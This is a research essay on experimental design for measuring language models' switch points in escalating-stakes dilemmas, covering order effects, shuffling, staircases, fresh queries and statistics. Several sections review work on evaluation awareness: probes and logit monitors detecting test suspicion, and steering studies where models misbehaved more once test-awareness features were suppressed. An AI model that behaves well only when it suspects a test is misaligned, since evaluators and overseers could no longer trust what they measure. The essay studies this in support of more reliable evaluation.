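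Some of the variation may depend on the model's task. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the scenario was. If the same is true here, adding lifelike detail to the confidence dilemma would reduce awareness less than giving the user a believable reason to ask the same thing six times.

Researchers can also examine the internal activations of open models. Heidari and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on prompts that announced an AI evaluator from those on prompts that announced a real user, then used the resulting direction to distinguish benchmark questions from real chats. The direction separated the two moderately well, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But a prompt's position along it hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never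 reached 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. Either models often recognize tests without saying so, or the direction partly reflects differences in style between benchmarks and chats.

Aranguri (2026), in *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, used a method between these two. He computed the probability that the model would write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning, by multiplying the probabilities of the phrase's tokens. With Kimi K2.5, this separated safety-test prompts from real chats with an AUROC of 0.79 after one run, while counting how often the model mentioned a test reached only 0.75 after 100 runs. The method gave 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning, so much of the signal was already in the prompt.

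All of these methods treat a prompt or a transcript as one item. No published experiment seems to have tracked a model's suspicion from question to question as a series grew, so the climb from 20 to 94 percent in the calculation above remains a guess. A researcher could test it with Aranguri's method by computing the probability of the same sentence before each of the six answers, each time on a copy of the conversation that is then discarded. The researcher could then repeat the measurement in a conversation with six unrelated dilemmas. If suspicion rose in both conversations, the model would be reacting to a run of dilemmas, but if it rose only in the stakes series, the changing number would be the likely reason.

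### Does suspicion change the answer?

The best evidence comes from experiments that directly manipulate a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found activations associated with test awareness in open reasoning models and used them to increase or decrease that awareness. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests and conformed to stereotypes, but the size and direction of the change differed between models. Aranguri cites his own experiment with Bloom, in which sentences in Kimi K2.5's reasoning that mentioned a test caused more refusals.

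In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn describes a similar result from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more often. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being observed, or the suppressed features may have done something else, such as making it wary of dubious requests in general.

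Studies that only observe the model provide weaker evidence. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* reports a 22-point change in behaviour that seemed to come from Qwen3 mentioning a test, but the effect disappeared in a new sample. Six models also refused more often on prompts that people had labelled as evaluations, and this finding was more durable. It doesn't require the models to have recognised a test, because prompts written to test safety may ask for more harmful things.

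A model's response also seems to depend on what kind of test it infers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that interprets the prompt as a test of the model's ability to follow instructions from reasoning that interprets it as a test of the model's boundaries. According to the paper's abstract, Qwen3-32B complied with a set of safety prompts 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. The more harmful prompts may have been the ones that looked like boundary tests, so the model's interpretation may not explain the whole gap. Still, a researcher can't predict how the answer will change just from knowing that the model recognized a test.

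### People who guess the purpose

Psychologists have long had the same worry about human subjects. Orne (1962), in *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, used the term *demand characteristics* for cues that reveal what an experimenter hopes to find, and argued that people often try to be good subjects by acting on those cues. Zizzo (2010), in *Experimenter Demand Effects in Economic Experiments*, distinguished the social pressure to please the experimenter from a purely cognitive effect, in which people use the cues to work out what the task is.

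The cognitive version applies easily to a language model because it requires no wish for approval. Anyone who gets the same question with six different amounts can infer that the answer is supposed to change with the amount. A model that keeps the secret at every amount in separate conversations might therefore disclose it at $10 million in a shared one, and the researcher would report a switch point that the series of questions had created.

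### What to expect in the confidence dilemma

The model could think either answer is the approved one. If it takes the questions as a test of privacy, it should hold more often, and if it takes them as a test of whether it protects people from harm, it should yield more often. If it concludes that someone is looking for its threshold, it may choose an amount it considers defensible and answer consistently around it, which would give a steep curve centred on that amount. The experiments on refusals are weak evidence for holding, but they involved harmful requests.

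The shift may also be sudden. Suppose that, on the invented curve with a = −8 and b = 2, the model recognizes a privacy test at the fourth question, and that this recognition lowers the logit of yielding by 3 from that question on. The table shows how often the model would disclose.

| Loss | Fresh query | Rising order | Falling order |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2% | 2% | under 1% |
| $1,000 | 12% | 12% | 1% |
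| $10,000 | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| $100,000 | 88% | 27% | 88% |
| $1 million | 98% | 73% | 98% |
| $10 million | over 99% | 95% | over 99% |

In rising order, the model becomes less willing to disclose when the loss grows from $10,000 to $100,000. Sensibly weighing a promise against money would not produce this drop, nor would assimilation to the previous answer, though strong contrast could. In falling order, the same recognition of a test produces an unusually clean curve, with a sharp switch between $100,000 and $10,000. A researcher who ran only the falling series would probably accept this result. If the model instead thought disclosure was the approved answer, the rising series would look clean and the falling series would show the reversal.

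To find out whether recognition causes such a dip, the researcher can start the rising series at $10 instead of $100. A dip that depends on the amount will stay at $100,000, whereas one that depends on being fourth in the series will move to $10,000. In real data, a dip caused by recognition would be spread over several questions, because the model would recognize the test at different points in different runs. Putting unrelated questions between those in the series might also delay recognition by hiding the pattern.

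### When one dilemma already looks like a test

A model may, however, recognize the test the first time, because a secret, a stranger's money and a demand for a yes or no make a rather artificial story. If so, fresh queries won't make it less suspicious. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that probes in Llama 3.3 70B correctly classified existing safety evaluations as tests. Aranguri's signal was also present before the model began to reason.

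The objection is correct. Fresh queries remove only the suspicion that the sequence adds. Any suspicion that a single dilemma arouses still affects every fresh query, so the measured switch point may differ from the one the model would show with a real user. This is a serious problem for predicting behaviour in ordinary use, but it isn't carryover, because no earlier question caused it.

The sequence can distort a model's answers even when the model is already sure it is being tested, because it can change what the model thinks the test measures. One question about $10,000 might look like a test of privacy, while six questions with rising amounts look like a search for the amount that would change the model's answer. The model could stay 99 percent sure throughout that someone is testing it, even as its idea of the right answer changed completely.

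Researchers can measure how the model reacts to a test without asking the whole series of questions, by copying the condition in which Salecha and colleagues named the survey. They would send the $10,000 question as a fresh query in four versions: with no label, or with a statement that it belongs to an evaluation, to an evaluation of confidentiality, or to an evaluation of preventing harm to others. If the labels make no difference at $10,000, where the model is most easily swayed, test inference is unlikely to explain much of the carryover in a shared conversation. If they do make a difference, its size shows how far suspicion could move the answer, but researchers still have to show that the series makes the model suspect a test. A label may also have more effect than a conclusion the model reaches by itself, because it states exactly what the test is for.

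## Randomized order and interleaved questions

Anchoring, consistency effects and test inference all depend on earlier text in the context. A researcher who keeps the questions in one conversation can't remove that text but can rearrange it, so that no stakes level always follows the same text. Nobody seems to have compared these rearrangements on a series of questions that differ in stakes. The figures for the confidence dilemma below therefore come from the invented curve, and the other evidence comes from research on human perception and on other language model tasks.

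The simplest change is to shuffle the six amounts into a new order for each conversation. Perception researchers call the equivalent procedure the method of constant stimuli. According to a teaching page from Hanover College, the random order stops the observer from anticipating the next stimulus, but the method can take a long time.

In a rising series, $10,000 always follows $1,000, and the model has nearly always held its position until then. After shuffling, $10,000 follows $100 in some conversations and $10 million in others. A regression can then separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the previous answer, which is hardly possible when the amounts always rise.

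Shuffling also puts each amount first in about a sixth of the conversations, where there is no history to affect the answer. The researcher can treat these first answers as responses to fresh queries and compare them with later answers to the same question to measure carryover. This is probably the best reason to shuffle, though it takes 600 conversations to get 100 first answers at each of the six levels.

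### What shuffling leaves behind

Random order doesn't remove carryover. It mixes different histories together, and the result depends on the mixture. In the logit model from earlier, with b = 2 and c = 0.8, the switch point is about $25,000 after a hold and about $4,000 after a yield. If half of the previous answers are holds, the pooled probability of yielding is

P(yield) = ½ · σ(b(x − x₀) − c) + ½ · σ(b(x − x₀) + c)

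where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At x = x₀ the two terms average to exactly one half, so the switch point stays at $10,000. But the slope there is 4 · σ(c) · (1 − σ(c)) times its fresh value, or 0.86, a fall of about 14 percent. The model would look less decisive than it is, because the researcher has averaged two steeper curves that lie in different places.

The previous answers are balanced only if the amounts are balanced around the switch point. When the amounts run from $100 to $10 million, two of the five amounts other than $10,000 lie below the switch point and three lie above it, so about 60 percent of the answers just before the $10,000 question are yields. Excluding conversations that open with $10,000, the measured switch point is about $8,200. If the researcher had instead chosen $1 to $100,000, four of the other five amounts would lie below the switch point, about 80 percent of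 the previous answers would be holds, and the measured switch point would be about $18,000, or 1.8 times the true value. Two researchers testing the same model would therefore get prices for breaking a confidence that differ by more than a factor of two, even though both shuffled properly.

Anchoring to the first amount also makes the switch point depend on the range, but in the opposite direction. With γ = 0.3, as before, each conversation's switch point moves 30 percent of the way towards its opening amount on the logarithmic scale. Over all six openings, the average switch point is about $14,000 for the range from $100 to $10 million and about $3,500 for the range from $1 to $100,000. The two kinds of carryover could partly cancel, and nobody could detect this by testing only one range.

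Testing a second range of amounts is therefore a useful check. If the switch point moves when the researcher adds smaller amounts and drops the largest, something other than the dilemma is influencing the answers. If a pilot study has roughly located the switch point, the researcher can centre the amounts on it. In the confidence dilemma, adding $10 would put three amounts on each side of $10,000.

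### Orders in which every amount follows every other

A handful of random shuffles can be lopsided by bad luck. Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to avoid this when researchers apply several treatments in succession to the same experimental unit. His orders place each treatment directly after every other treatment equally often. An even number of treatments n takes n orders, and an odd number takes 2n. For the confidence dilemma, six conversations are enough:

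| Conversation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $1,000 | $10 million | $10,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
| B | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100 | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 million |
| C | $10,000 | $100,000 | $1,000 | $1 million | $100 | $10 million |
| D | $100,000 | $1 million | $10,000 | $10 million | $1,000 | $100 |
| E | $1 million | $10 million | $100,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
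| F | $10 million | $100 | $1 million | $1,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Across the table's six rows, every amount appears once in each position and once directly after each of the other five. With the amounts numbered from 0 to 5, the first row is 0, 1, 5, 2, 4, 3. Each later row adds one to every entry in the row before it, with 5 going back to 0.

However, a Williams design balances the amounts, while the pull in the logit model comes from the answers. In the table, $10,000 follows two amounts at which the language model usually holds and three at which it usually yields, so the 60 percent from the previous calculation remains. The design makes the mixture of histories exact, but it can't correct for an off-centre range of amounts.

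These orders also balance only the immediately preceding question. VSNi, a statistics software company, describes a program that generates them for the usual case, where carryover is assumed to last one period. That assumption is doubtful for language models, since Simhi and colleagues found that answers two and three turns back still had some influence. *Experimental Designs Balanced for Pairs of Residual Effects* (1950) balances the two preceding treatments with n(n − 1) orders, which is 30 for six amounts. An even simpler option is to run all 720 possible orders of the six amounts, which balances histories of every length. This takes 4,320 questions, too many for a human subject but feasible with a language model.

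### Rising and falling pairs

Researchers who want to keep the escalation can't shuffle the questions, but they can pair each rising conversation with a falling one. Comparing the two measures hysteresis directly and requires only two orders, but averaging their switch points works only under the conditions described earlier.

Research on human perception shows that presenting stimuli in only one direction can give misleading results. *The dependence of frequencies of seeing on procedural variables* found that people's chance of saying yes to a stimulus shifted one way when every series rose in strength and the opposite way when every series fell, compared with when rising and falling series alternated. The paper suggests that what happens after a series ends may be responsible. When every series rises, for instance, the third yes ends the series and a weak stimulus follows.

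Giving each run its own conversation prevents one series from affecting the language model's answers in the next, so the rising and falling runs should never share one. If they did, the falling run would begin with six amounts and six answers already in the context, and the researcher would be comparing a first series with a second instead of comparing two directions.

### Two staircases at once

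The staircase described earlier raises the amount after a hold and lowers it after a yield, so holds and yields occur in nearly equal numbers wherever the switch point is. With a fixed list, the researcher would have to guess a range centred on the switch point to get the same balance.

The amount and the previous answer remain correlated, since a question above the switch point usually follows a hold and one below it usually follows a yield. With c = 0.8, the model discloses at $100,000 in 77 percent of cases after a hold, compared with 88 percent in a fresh query. At $1,000, it discloses in 23 percent of cases after a yield, compared with 12 percent in a fresh query. As a result, the staircase moves further from the switch point and the curve looks flatter.

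Cornsweet (1962), in *The staircase-method in psychophysics*, worried that people quickly notice how a staircase works. Someone who has just said no four times in a row approaches the fifth trial differently from the first. Subjects could even produce meaningful-looking data with their eyes shut, because a suitable mixture of yes and no answers will keep the staircase steady at any level. An honest subject's biases could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

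He considered scattering random stimulus values among the real ones to hide the pattern. He rejected the idea because the extra trials waste effort and because the choice of random values would bring anchoring back in. His solution was to run two staircases together and pick at random which one supplies the next trial. In the confidence dilemma, staircase A could start at $100 and staircase B at $10 million. The conversation might then go

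- B: $10 million, yield
- A: $100, hold
- A: $1,000, hold
- B: $1 million, yield
- A: $10,000, hold
- B: $100,000, yield

and so on until the two staircases meet and keep crossing each other. Cornsweet argued that no pattern of blind answers could bring them together and hold them there, so if they do meet and run level, the subject must be responding to the stimulus. His evidence was this argument and some sample recordings. He didn't measure how much bias the second staircase removed.

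The argument only partly applies to a language model. A person with closed eyes can't tell a bright light from a dim one, but the model receives the exact amount in each question, along with every amount before it. Suppose that after a few questions it starts treating $50,000 as a defensible limit because the conversation looks like a search for one. Both staircases will then converge on $50,000, even if the model would have switched at $10,000 in fresh queries. Convergence shows that the amount affects the answer, but it doesn't rule out that the conversation moved the switch point.

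The second staircase could also use a different dilemma, such as whether to break a promise to attend a wedding in order to prevent a financial loss. Neighbouring questions would then have less in common. Going by Armstrong's yes/no experiment, this might weaken assimilation but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

### Balanced histories in twelve models

The largest experiment on how a mixture of earlier answers affects the next one is Temkit's *AMEL* (2026), short for accumulated message effect on LLM judgments. It does not examine stakes. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered yes or no to questions such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. The models saw each of the 63 test items either with no history or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments, which Temkit had written in advance. Those judgments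 were 90 percent no, 90 percent yes, or half and half. Ten repetitions per condition produced 84,088 responses.

In 15.3 percent of the combinations of model, item and history, the model's most common answer differed from the one it gave without a history. Chance can explain only a small part of this, since most items got the same answer in all ten repetitions when presented alone.

The direction of the shift is harder to establish, because Temkit's definition of the score conflicts with his reading of it. He defines the score as the probability of the most common answer in the history, minus the probability of the same answer without a history. A positive score therefore means assimilation. After histories of mostly "no", the average score was −0.113, which should mean that the models answered "no" less often, but Temkit reads it as a shift towards "no".

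Other results in the preprint favour the definition. When Temkit measured token probabilities in GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B on the code questions, the probability of yes rose after both mostly-yes and mostly-no histories. He also lists five comments that GPT-4.1 Nano called inappropriate ten times out of ten on their own, but appropriate every time after a mostly-no history. If the definition is right, both kinds of history moved the models towards yes on average, since the score after mostly-yes histories was +0.053. That would be a general shift rather than assimilation or contrast. The raw answers are public, so counting the yeses would settle this. Until someone does, the preprint is better evidence for the size of the shifts than for their direction.

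The shifts were larger where the models were less certain. The average score had a magnitude of 0.135 on items where a model's answers were most divided without a history, and 0.041 on items where it always gave the same answer. Temkit also reports a correlation of 0.47 between uncertainty and the absolute size of the shift, but part of that must be noise, because two batches of ten answers to an evenly balanced question differ by about 18 percentage points on average even when nothing has changed. Still, the difference in average scores is consistent with the logit model, in which the same pull moves the yield rate most near the switch point.

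The half-and-half histories matter most for randomization, because a well-centred shuffle is meant to produce them. They also shifted the answers from where they had been without a history, by 0.101 on average, almost as much as the mostly-no histories did. In the logit model, a balanced history leaves the switch point in place, so these results suggest that the model needs another term for whether any judgments were requested earlier.

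The effect was almost the same after 5 earlier judgments as after 50. The experiment didn't test histories shorter than 5, so it doesn't show how the effect builds up within a six-question stakes series, where only the last question follows five earlier answers.

Temkit then let three small models judge 21 items in one conversation, with their own answers as the history. In the fixed order, items that deserved a yes came first, then ambiguous ones, then those that deserved a no. The share of no answers rose from 7 percent near the start to 100 percent by the fourteenth question. In the balanced order, which alternated between items that deserved a yes and those that deserved a no, the answers showed no drift.

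This is weak evidence that interleaving worked, because the clear no items began at about the fourteenth position. As Temkit acknowledges, a model with no memory would have produced much the same climb. A rising stakes series has the same problem. The comparison with answers given without a history is more informative, and it doesn't favour the balanced order. The average score was −0.015 in the fixed order, which was not significant, and −0.116 in the balanced order. Opposite shifts may have cancelled out in the fixed order, but the balanced order clearly didn't reproduce the answers the models gave to each item alone.

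### Unrelated questions as filler

A researcher can separate the stakes questions with filler, such as questions about capital cities, instead of a second dilemma. The filler breaks up the run of near-identical stories and spaces the answers further apart.

Temkit tested filler of this kind on GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, using the code questions. He compared 50 balanced judgments with 50 factual questions and answers. The balanced judgments shifted the score by 0.30 in GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.45 in Llama. The factual questions shifted it by 0.05 in GPT-4.1 Nano, which was within the range of chance, and by 0.18 in Llama. Factual questions are evidently much safer filler than further judgments, although they still shifted Llama's answers.

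It is less clear whether distance helps. In another test on the same two models, Temkit put five mostly-no judgments at the start, at the end, or spread through a conversation of 50, and filled the other 45 turns with balanced judgments. The average score was between −0.36 and −0.39 in all three cases, so he concludes that position is irrelevant. But 50 balanced judgments alone had already shifted these models by 0.30 and 0.45, an average of about 0.38. The filler could have caused the entire shift, so the test is weak evidence about the effect of the five judgments or their position. Repeating it with factual filler would be more informative.

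Filler also makes the context longer. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions. They tested six models, all now old, after 4,000 to 64,000 tokens of earlier conversation. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 52.4 percent to 45.3 percent after 4,000 tokens of unrelated chats and was about the same, 45.8 percent, after 64,000.

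The losses were much greater when the earlier text was a quiz on subjects such as history and law and the instructions appeared only at the top. Gemini Flash's score fell from 47.6 to 12.8 percent at 64,000 tokens. When Hankache and colleagues repeated the instructions just before the science question, it scored 43.8 percent. Much of the loss came from answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

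The experiment shows that unrelated text can affect a model's later answers, but it measured accuracy on science questions, not switch points. A model that becomes slightly worse at chemistry may not change the stakes at which it would reveal a secret. If a question and its answer take up 150 tokens, the six stakes questions total 900 tokens. Adding five filler questions between each pair raises the total to about 4,650, in the range where GPT-4o's accuracy had already fallen seven points. The researcher should repeat the answer format with every stakes question, use filler that doesn't call for a yes or a no, and include a control conversation with filler and only one stakes question.

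### The price of rearranging

In a shared conversation, the model receives all the earlier questions along with each new one. Six questions of equal length therefore require it to process 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 question-lengths of text, compared with 6 for separate queries. Adding five prewritten filler questions of the same length between each consecutive pair raises the total to 96. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the price but doesn't shorten the context.

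Shuffling hides the steady tenfold rise, but it may also make the conversation look more like a test. A user in a worsening crisis might report a growing loss, but it makes no sense for a third person to stand to lose $10 million in one message and $1,000 in the next. The researcher could introduce each question as a new case, though the repeated story would still stand out. Nobody seems to have measured whether models are more likely to treat a shuffled or a rising series as a test. Aranguri's method of computing the probability of a sentence about testing would be a practical way to find out.

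If suspicion pushes every answer in the same direction, shuffling won't balance it out, and a second staircase won't either.

Researchers who study escalation itself, as Wu and colleagues did, should keep the rising order, because shuffling would remove the escalation. They should describe the result as the model's behaviour in a conversation with rising stakes, not as a measure of how much weight it gives to keeping a confidence.

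### Counting conversations instead of answers

One hundred conversations of six questions each produce 600 answers, but these are not independent observations because each answer may influence the next. If the model writes out its reasoning, a sentence about the importance of trust in its first reply may influence all five later ones. If the model happens to be lenient or strict throughout each conversation, the 600 answers contain less information about its switch point than answers to 600 questions asked in separate conversations would.

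Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, shows how much this can matter. He uses a correction from climate science,

effective number of observations = n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one turn's value and the next. In his worked example, 200 turns with ρ = 0.8 are worth about 22 independent ones, and a correlation that had a p-value of 0.034 now has one of 0.51.

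He applied this correction, together with resampling of whole conversations, to measurements from 202 real conversations between people and chatbots. Of the 81 associations that looked significant when he pooled all the turns, 34 (42 percent) were no longer significant. In data he had set aside, 57 percent of the associations that remained significant replicated, compared with 30 percent of those that had passed only the pooled test. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to stakes series, because the data came from five users and included running totals, which by construction change little from turn to turn.

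Contrary to Schessl's claim, ignoring the dependence does not always make results from a stakes series look stronger than they are. The warning does apply to the estimated switch point, which shifts when the model is strict throughout a conversation. But the slope depends on differences between amounts within the same conversation, and strictness common to all six answers largely cancels out of those differences. Contrast makes ρ negative, and the formula then gives more effective observations than answers.

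An easy way to estimate the uncertainty correctly is to reduce each conversation to its number of holds, which is enough if the model almost always holds at the lowest amount and yields at the highest. With amounts from $100 to $10 million, a conversation's estimate of the switch point, in powers of ten, is 1.5 plus its number of holds. On the invented curve without carryover, the average is 2.5 holds, which gives the correct switch point of 4, or $10,000. The researcher then averages the 100 estimates and computes the standard error from how much they vary. If the answers within a conversation were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from about $7,300 to $13,700. If they were positively correlated, the hold counts would vary more and the interval would be wider. The calculation doesn't use the order of the questions, so it works for shuffled, rising and falling conversations,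 though not for staircases.

A researcher who fits a whole response curve can use a bootstrap to get an interval for the switch point. They draw 100 conversations at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, keep all the answers from each, and fit the curve. Schessl repeats this 2,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the resulting switch points forms the interval. With a Williams design, the researcher should draw separately within each of the six orders to keep every sample balanced.

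Answers can also depend on each other because they concern the same material. In Temkit's experiment, the shift on the comment questions had a p-value below one in ten million when he treated every score as independent. When he resampled whole items instead, the interval for the effect ran from −0.23 to +0.01, which includes zero. A researcher who writes the confidence dilemma in ten versions should resample both versions and conversations, because a thousand conversations about one version provide little evidence of how the model would treat the other nine.

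## Fresh queries and rebuilt histories

Shuffling and interleaving change which questions come before the $10,000 question, but they leave earlier text in the context. A fresh query contains only the $10,000 question, so the model's answer can't depend on comparison with an earlier amount, consistency with an earlier answer or the pattern of rising amounts. Temkit found in the *AMEL* experiment that even balanced histories shift a model's answers, and recommends a fresh context for every judgement.

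Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose between 1,000 units of pay in a month and a larger sum later, clearing the history before every choice. When the larger sum came a year after the smaller one, it took seven values from 1,050 to 3,000 units, so these choices form a stakes series. The size of the later sum affected GPT-4's choices, though they were less patient than those of human subjects usually are. It had no effect on GPT-3.5's choices.

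### What a fresh query leaves in place

Goli and Singh's queries still all opened with the same exchange, a request to act as a survey participant and a reply the researchers had written in which the model agrees. This exchange kept the model from declining to choose. It was the same for every amount, so it couldn't cause carryover, but it may have shifted the answers at all amounts together. A shared system prompt can do the same.

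A switch point from fresh queries is free of carryover, but it still depends on the prompt. GPT-4 became more patient when Goli and Singh asked it to explain its reasoning before choosing, and both models were more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future in the present tense.

Models also tend to favour an option because of its position or label. Goli and Singh put the sooner payment first in half of the queries. In *BayesBench*, a set of tests of how models update their beliefs during a conversation, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ask each two-way question twice with the labels swapped and average the two probabilities. They prove that this cancels the bias if a label adds a fixed amount to its option's probability. In the logit model used here, a label would more naturally add a fixed amount to the log-odds. Averaging the probabilities then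 preserves the switch point but flattens the curve, as shuffling does. Averaging the log-odds avoids the flattening.

Opening a new chat window doesn't guarantee a fresh query. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so the $100 question could influence the $10,000 question a day later. A researcher should turn such features off or, better, send the queries from a program that records everything it sends. To check for carryover, the researcher can put a made-up word in one query and ask for it in the next.

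The provider may also update the model during an experiment. If all the $100 queries went out on Monday and all the $10 million queries on Friday, an update on Wednesday would look like an effect of the stakes. Goli and Singh used dated versions of both models. Sending the queries in random order protects against unannounced changes.

Each query also has to contain all the relevant facts, and the steps of Wu and colleagues' wallet story lacked some of them when isolated. If a dilemma looks like a test to the model even on its own, it will look like one in every fresh query.

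### A staircase without a conversation

A staircase can also run on fresh queries, because only the experimenter's program needs to store the previous answer. If the model holds at $1,000, the program sends the full dilemma again with the amount changed to $10,000 and no mention of the first query. The probability that the model yields at $10,000 is then the same whether the previous amount was lower or higher, and Cornsweet's concern that people notice how a staircase works doesn't apply.

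On the invented curve with a = −8 and b = 2, a long staircase places most of its queries near $10,000, so it needs about half as many queries as a fixed list of the six amounts to locate the switch point equally precisely. But it gives little information about the ends of the curve. If the model went back to keeping the secret at $10 million, the staircase would probably never detect the change.

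### What pairing adds, and for whom

Participants in an experiment usually answer at every stakes level because this makes comparisons between levels more precise. Suppose half the participants tend to switch at $1,000 and the other half at $100,000, each with the usual slope of 2. The true disclosure rates are then 50 percent at $10,000 and 26 percent at $1,000, and a researcher wants to estimate the difference. If a separate group of 100 people answers each question, the estimate has a standard error of 6.6 points, partly because one group may happen to include more early switchers. If the same 100 people answer both questions, the number of early switchers affects both rates and largely cancels out of the difference, so the standard error falls to 5.1 points.

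Pairing helps much less with repeated calls to a language model than with people. Every call starts from the same model, so calls with the same prompt have no lasting differences like one person's tendency to switch early. Answers from fresh calls are therefore independent. Answers within one conversation may be correlated, but only through its text, so any correlation that would make pairing useful is itself carryover.

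This argument treats the model as one respondent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that. Seven open models repeatedly compared pairs from sets of 50 items. In one task, they chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Even with the prompt and the order of the options fixed, the models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A more often than random noise around a single ranking could explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted new answers better than one ranking did. In the runaway-car task, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The separate rankings remain a hypothesis, because Chawla and colleagues mention other explanations for such cycles, for instance that a chooser weighs several features of the items.

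If a model draws on different values from call to call, its answers in the confidence dilemma could look like those of the mixed group of people, with disclosure in 26 percent of calls at $1,000, 50 percent at $10,000 and 74 percent at $100,000. Fresh queries would measure these rates correctly, but they couldn't show whether the gradual curve came from one set of values that switches gradually or two sets that each switch more sharply. A shared conversation wouldn't settle this either, because if its answers clustered around an early or a late switch, the first answer might have determined the rest.

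Pairing does help when the researcher has the model play 20 different people, or words the dilemma in 20 ways. The model will give in at lower amounts in some versions than in others, just as some people give in sooner than others, so it is useful to compare the amounts within each version. This still doesn't require a shared conversation, because the researcher can send every version at every amount as a fresh query and match the answers by version afterwards.

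### The bill

Fresh queries repeat the dilemma every time, which seems wasteful. For example, a series might have 10 levels and 50 repetitions, with a 600-token scenario, 60-token questions that state the amount, and 10-token answers.

A fresh query contains 660 tokens, and 500 of them contain 330,000. In a conversation that gives the scenario once, the input for question k is

600 + 60k + 10(k − 1)

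because all the earlier questions and answers come along. Over ten questions this adds up to 9,750 tokens, and over 50 conversations to 487,500. A prompt that lists all ten questions has 1,200 tokens, or 60,000 for 50 repetitions.

*Prompt caching* reduces all three figures. The service stores its calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) relies on this to ask a model several yes/no questions about one conversation without reprocessing the conversation each time. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that reused text costs a tenth of the normal price and that the cache never expires.

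| Design | Input tokens | Equivalent at full price, with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh queries | 330,000 | about 34,000 |
| One question at a time in a conversation | 487,500 | about 50,000 to 78,000 |
| Whole list in one prompt | 60,000 | about 7,000 |

The conversations have a range because they can share cached text only as long as the model gives the same answers. Fresh queries benefit from caching if the scenario comes first and the amount comes at the end. A cached query is still fresh because the cache contains only what is in the prompt.

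Fresh queries take fewer input tokens than conversations, and only the list takes fewer than fresh queries. The comparison unfairly favors the conversations, which give the scenario only once. If every turn repeated the scenario, so that each question matched its fresh version exactly, the 50 conversations would take 1,837,500 input tokens before caching.

Output accounts for more of the cost when models reason at length. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, both fresh queries and conversations produce about half a million output tokens, which providers usually charge more for than input tokens. Goli and Singh collected only ten answers per condition when they asked GPT-4 for explanations, to keep the cost manageable. With an open model and one-word answers, a researcher can read the probabilities directly and needs only one query per level, or 6,600 tokens in all.

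### Is one amount enough to judge?

The best argument against fresh queries comes from research on how people compare options. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one, which Hsee called *separate evaluation*, offered $24 for the first or $20 for the second. People who saw both, which he called *joint evaluation*, offered $19 for the first and $27 for the second. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number had little effect on their offers until they had another to compare it with.

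A $10,000 loss, like the 10,000 entries, could be hard to judge on its own. A model that sees no other amount may rely on something easier to judge, such as having made a promise, and give nearly the same answer at every level. The researcher would then conclude that the model is insensitive to the amount, although its answers would differ if it saw two amounts together.

A model can give such a flat result even when it can tell the amounts apart, and one way to check is to offer both payments at the same time. GPT-3.5 ignored the size of the later payment, but Goli and Singh report that its choices did depend on the amounts when both payments came at the same time, so the delay had overridden the amounts.

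The objection seems fairly weak for money. Dollars are far more familiar than dictionary entries, and most people could say without any comparison that losing $10 million is worse than losing $100. The objection is more serious for a pain rating or a quantity of some pollutant. Researchers can address it by including the same reference point in every query, such as the third person having savings of $40,000. This may affect the switch point, but it would do so in every query, and the researcher can report the reference point or try another. Real users would also normally give an assistant only one amount, so separate evaluation is closer to ordinary use.

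Asking about all the amounts in one conversation might also lead the model to settle on a rule, such as disclosing only when the loss would ruin the person. In separate queries, it could justify some answers by the promise and others by the harm, which would make its answers look arbitrary. The rule is arguably a better guide to the model's values than a set of isolated answers.

But a rule that emerges in a conversation may depend heavily on how the conversation started. If Chawla and colleagues are right about the mixture of rankings, the model could adopt a different rule in each conversation and follow it to the end. A more direct method is to ask for the rule many times, each time in a separate query. If the model gives much the same rule each time, and its fresh answers at the various amounts agree with it, the principle existed before the conversation. If its stated rule is that only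 ruin justifies disclosure, but it discloses at $1,000 in a quarter of fresh queries, the rule doesn't describe how it decides single cases.

### Conversations that do escalate

Real users sometimes raise the stakes as they go. A person might mention a small debt, then a larger one, and finally say that a friend is about to lose their house. Fresh queries can't show what a model would do at the end of such a conversation.

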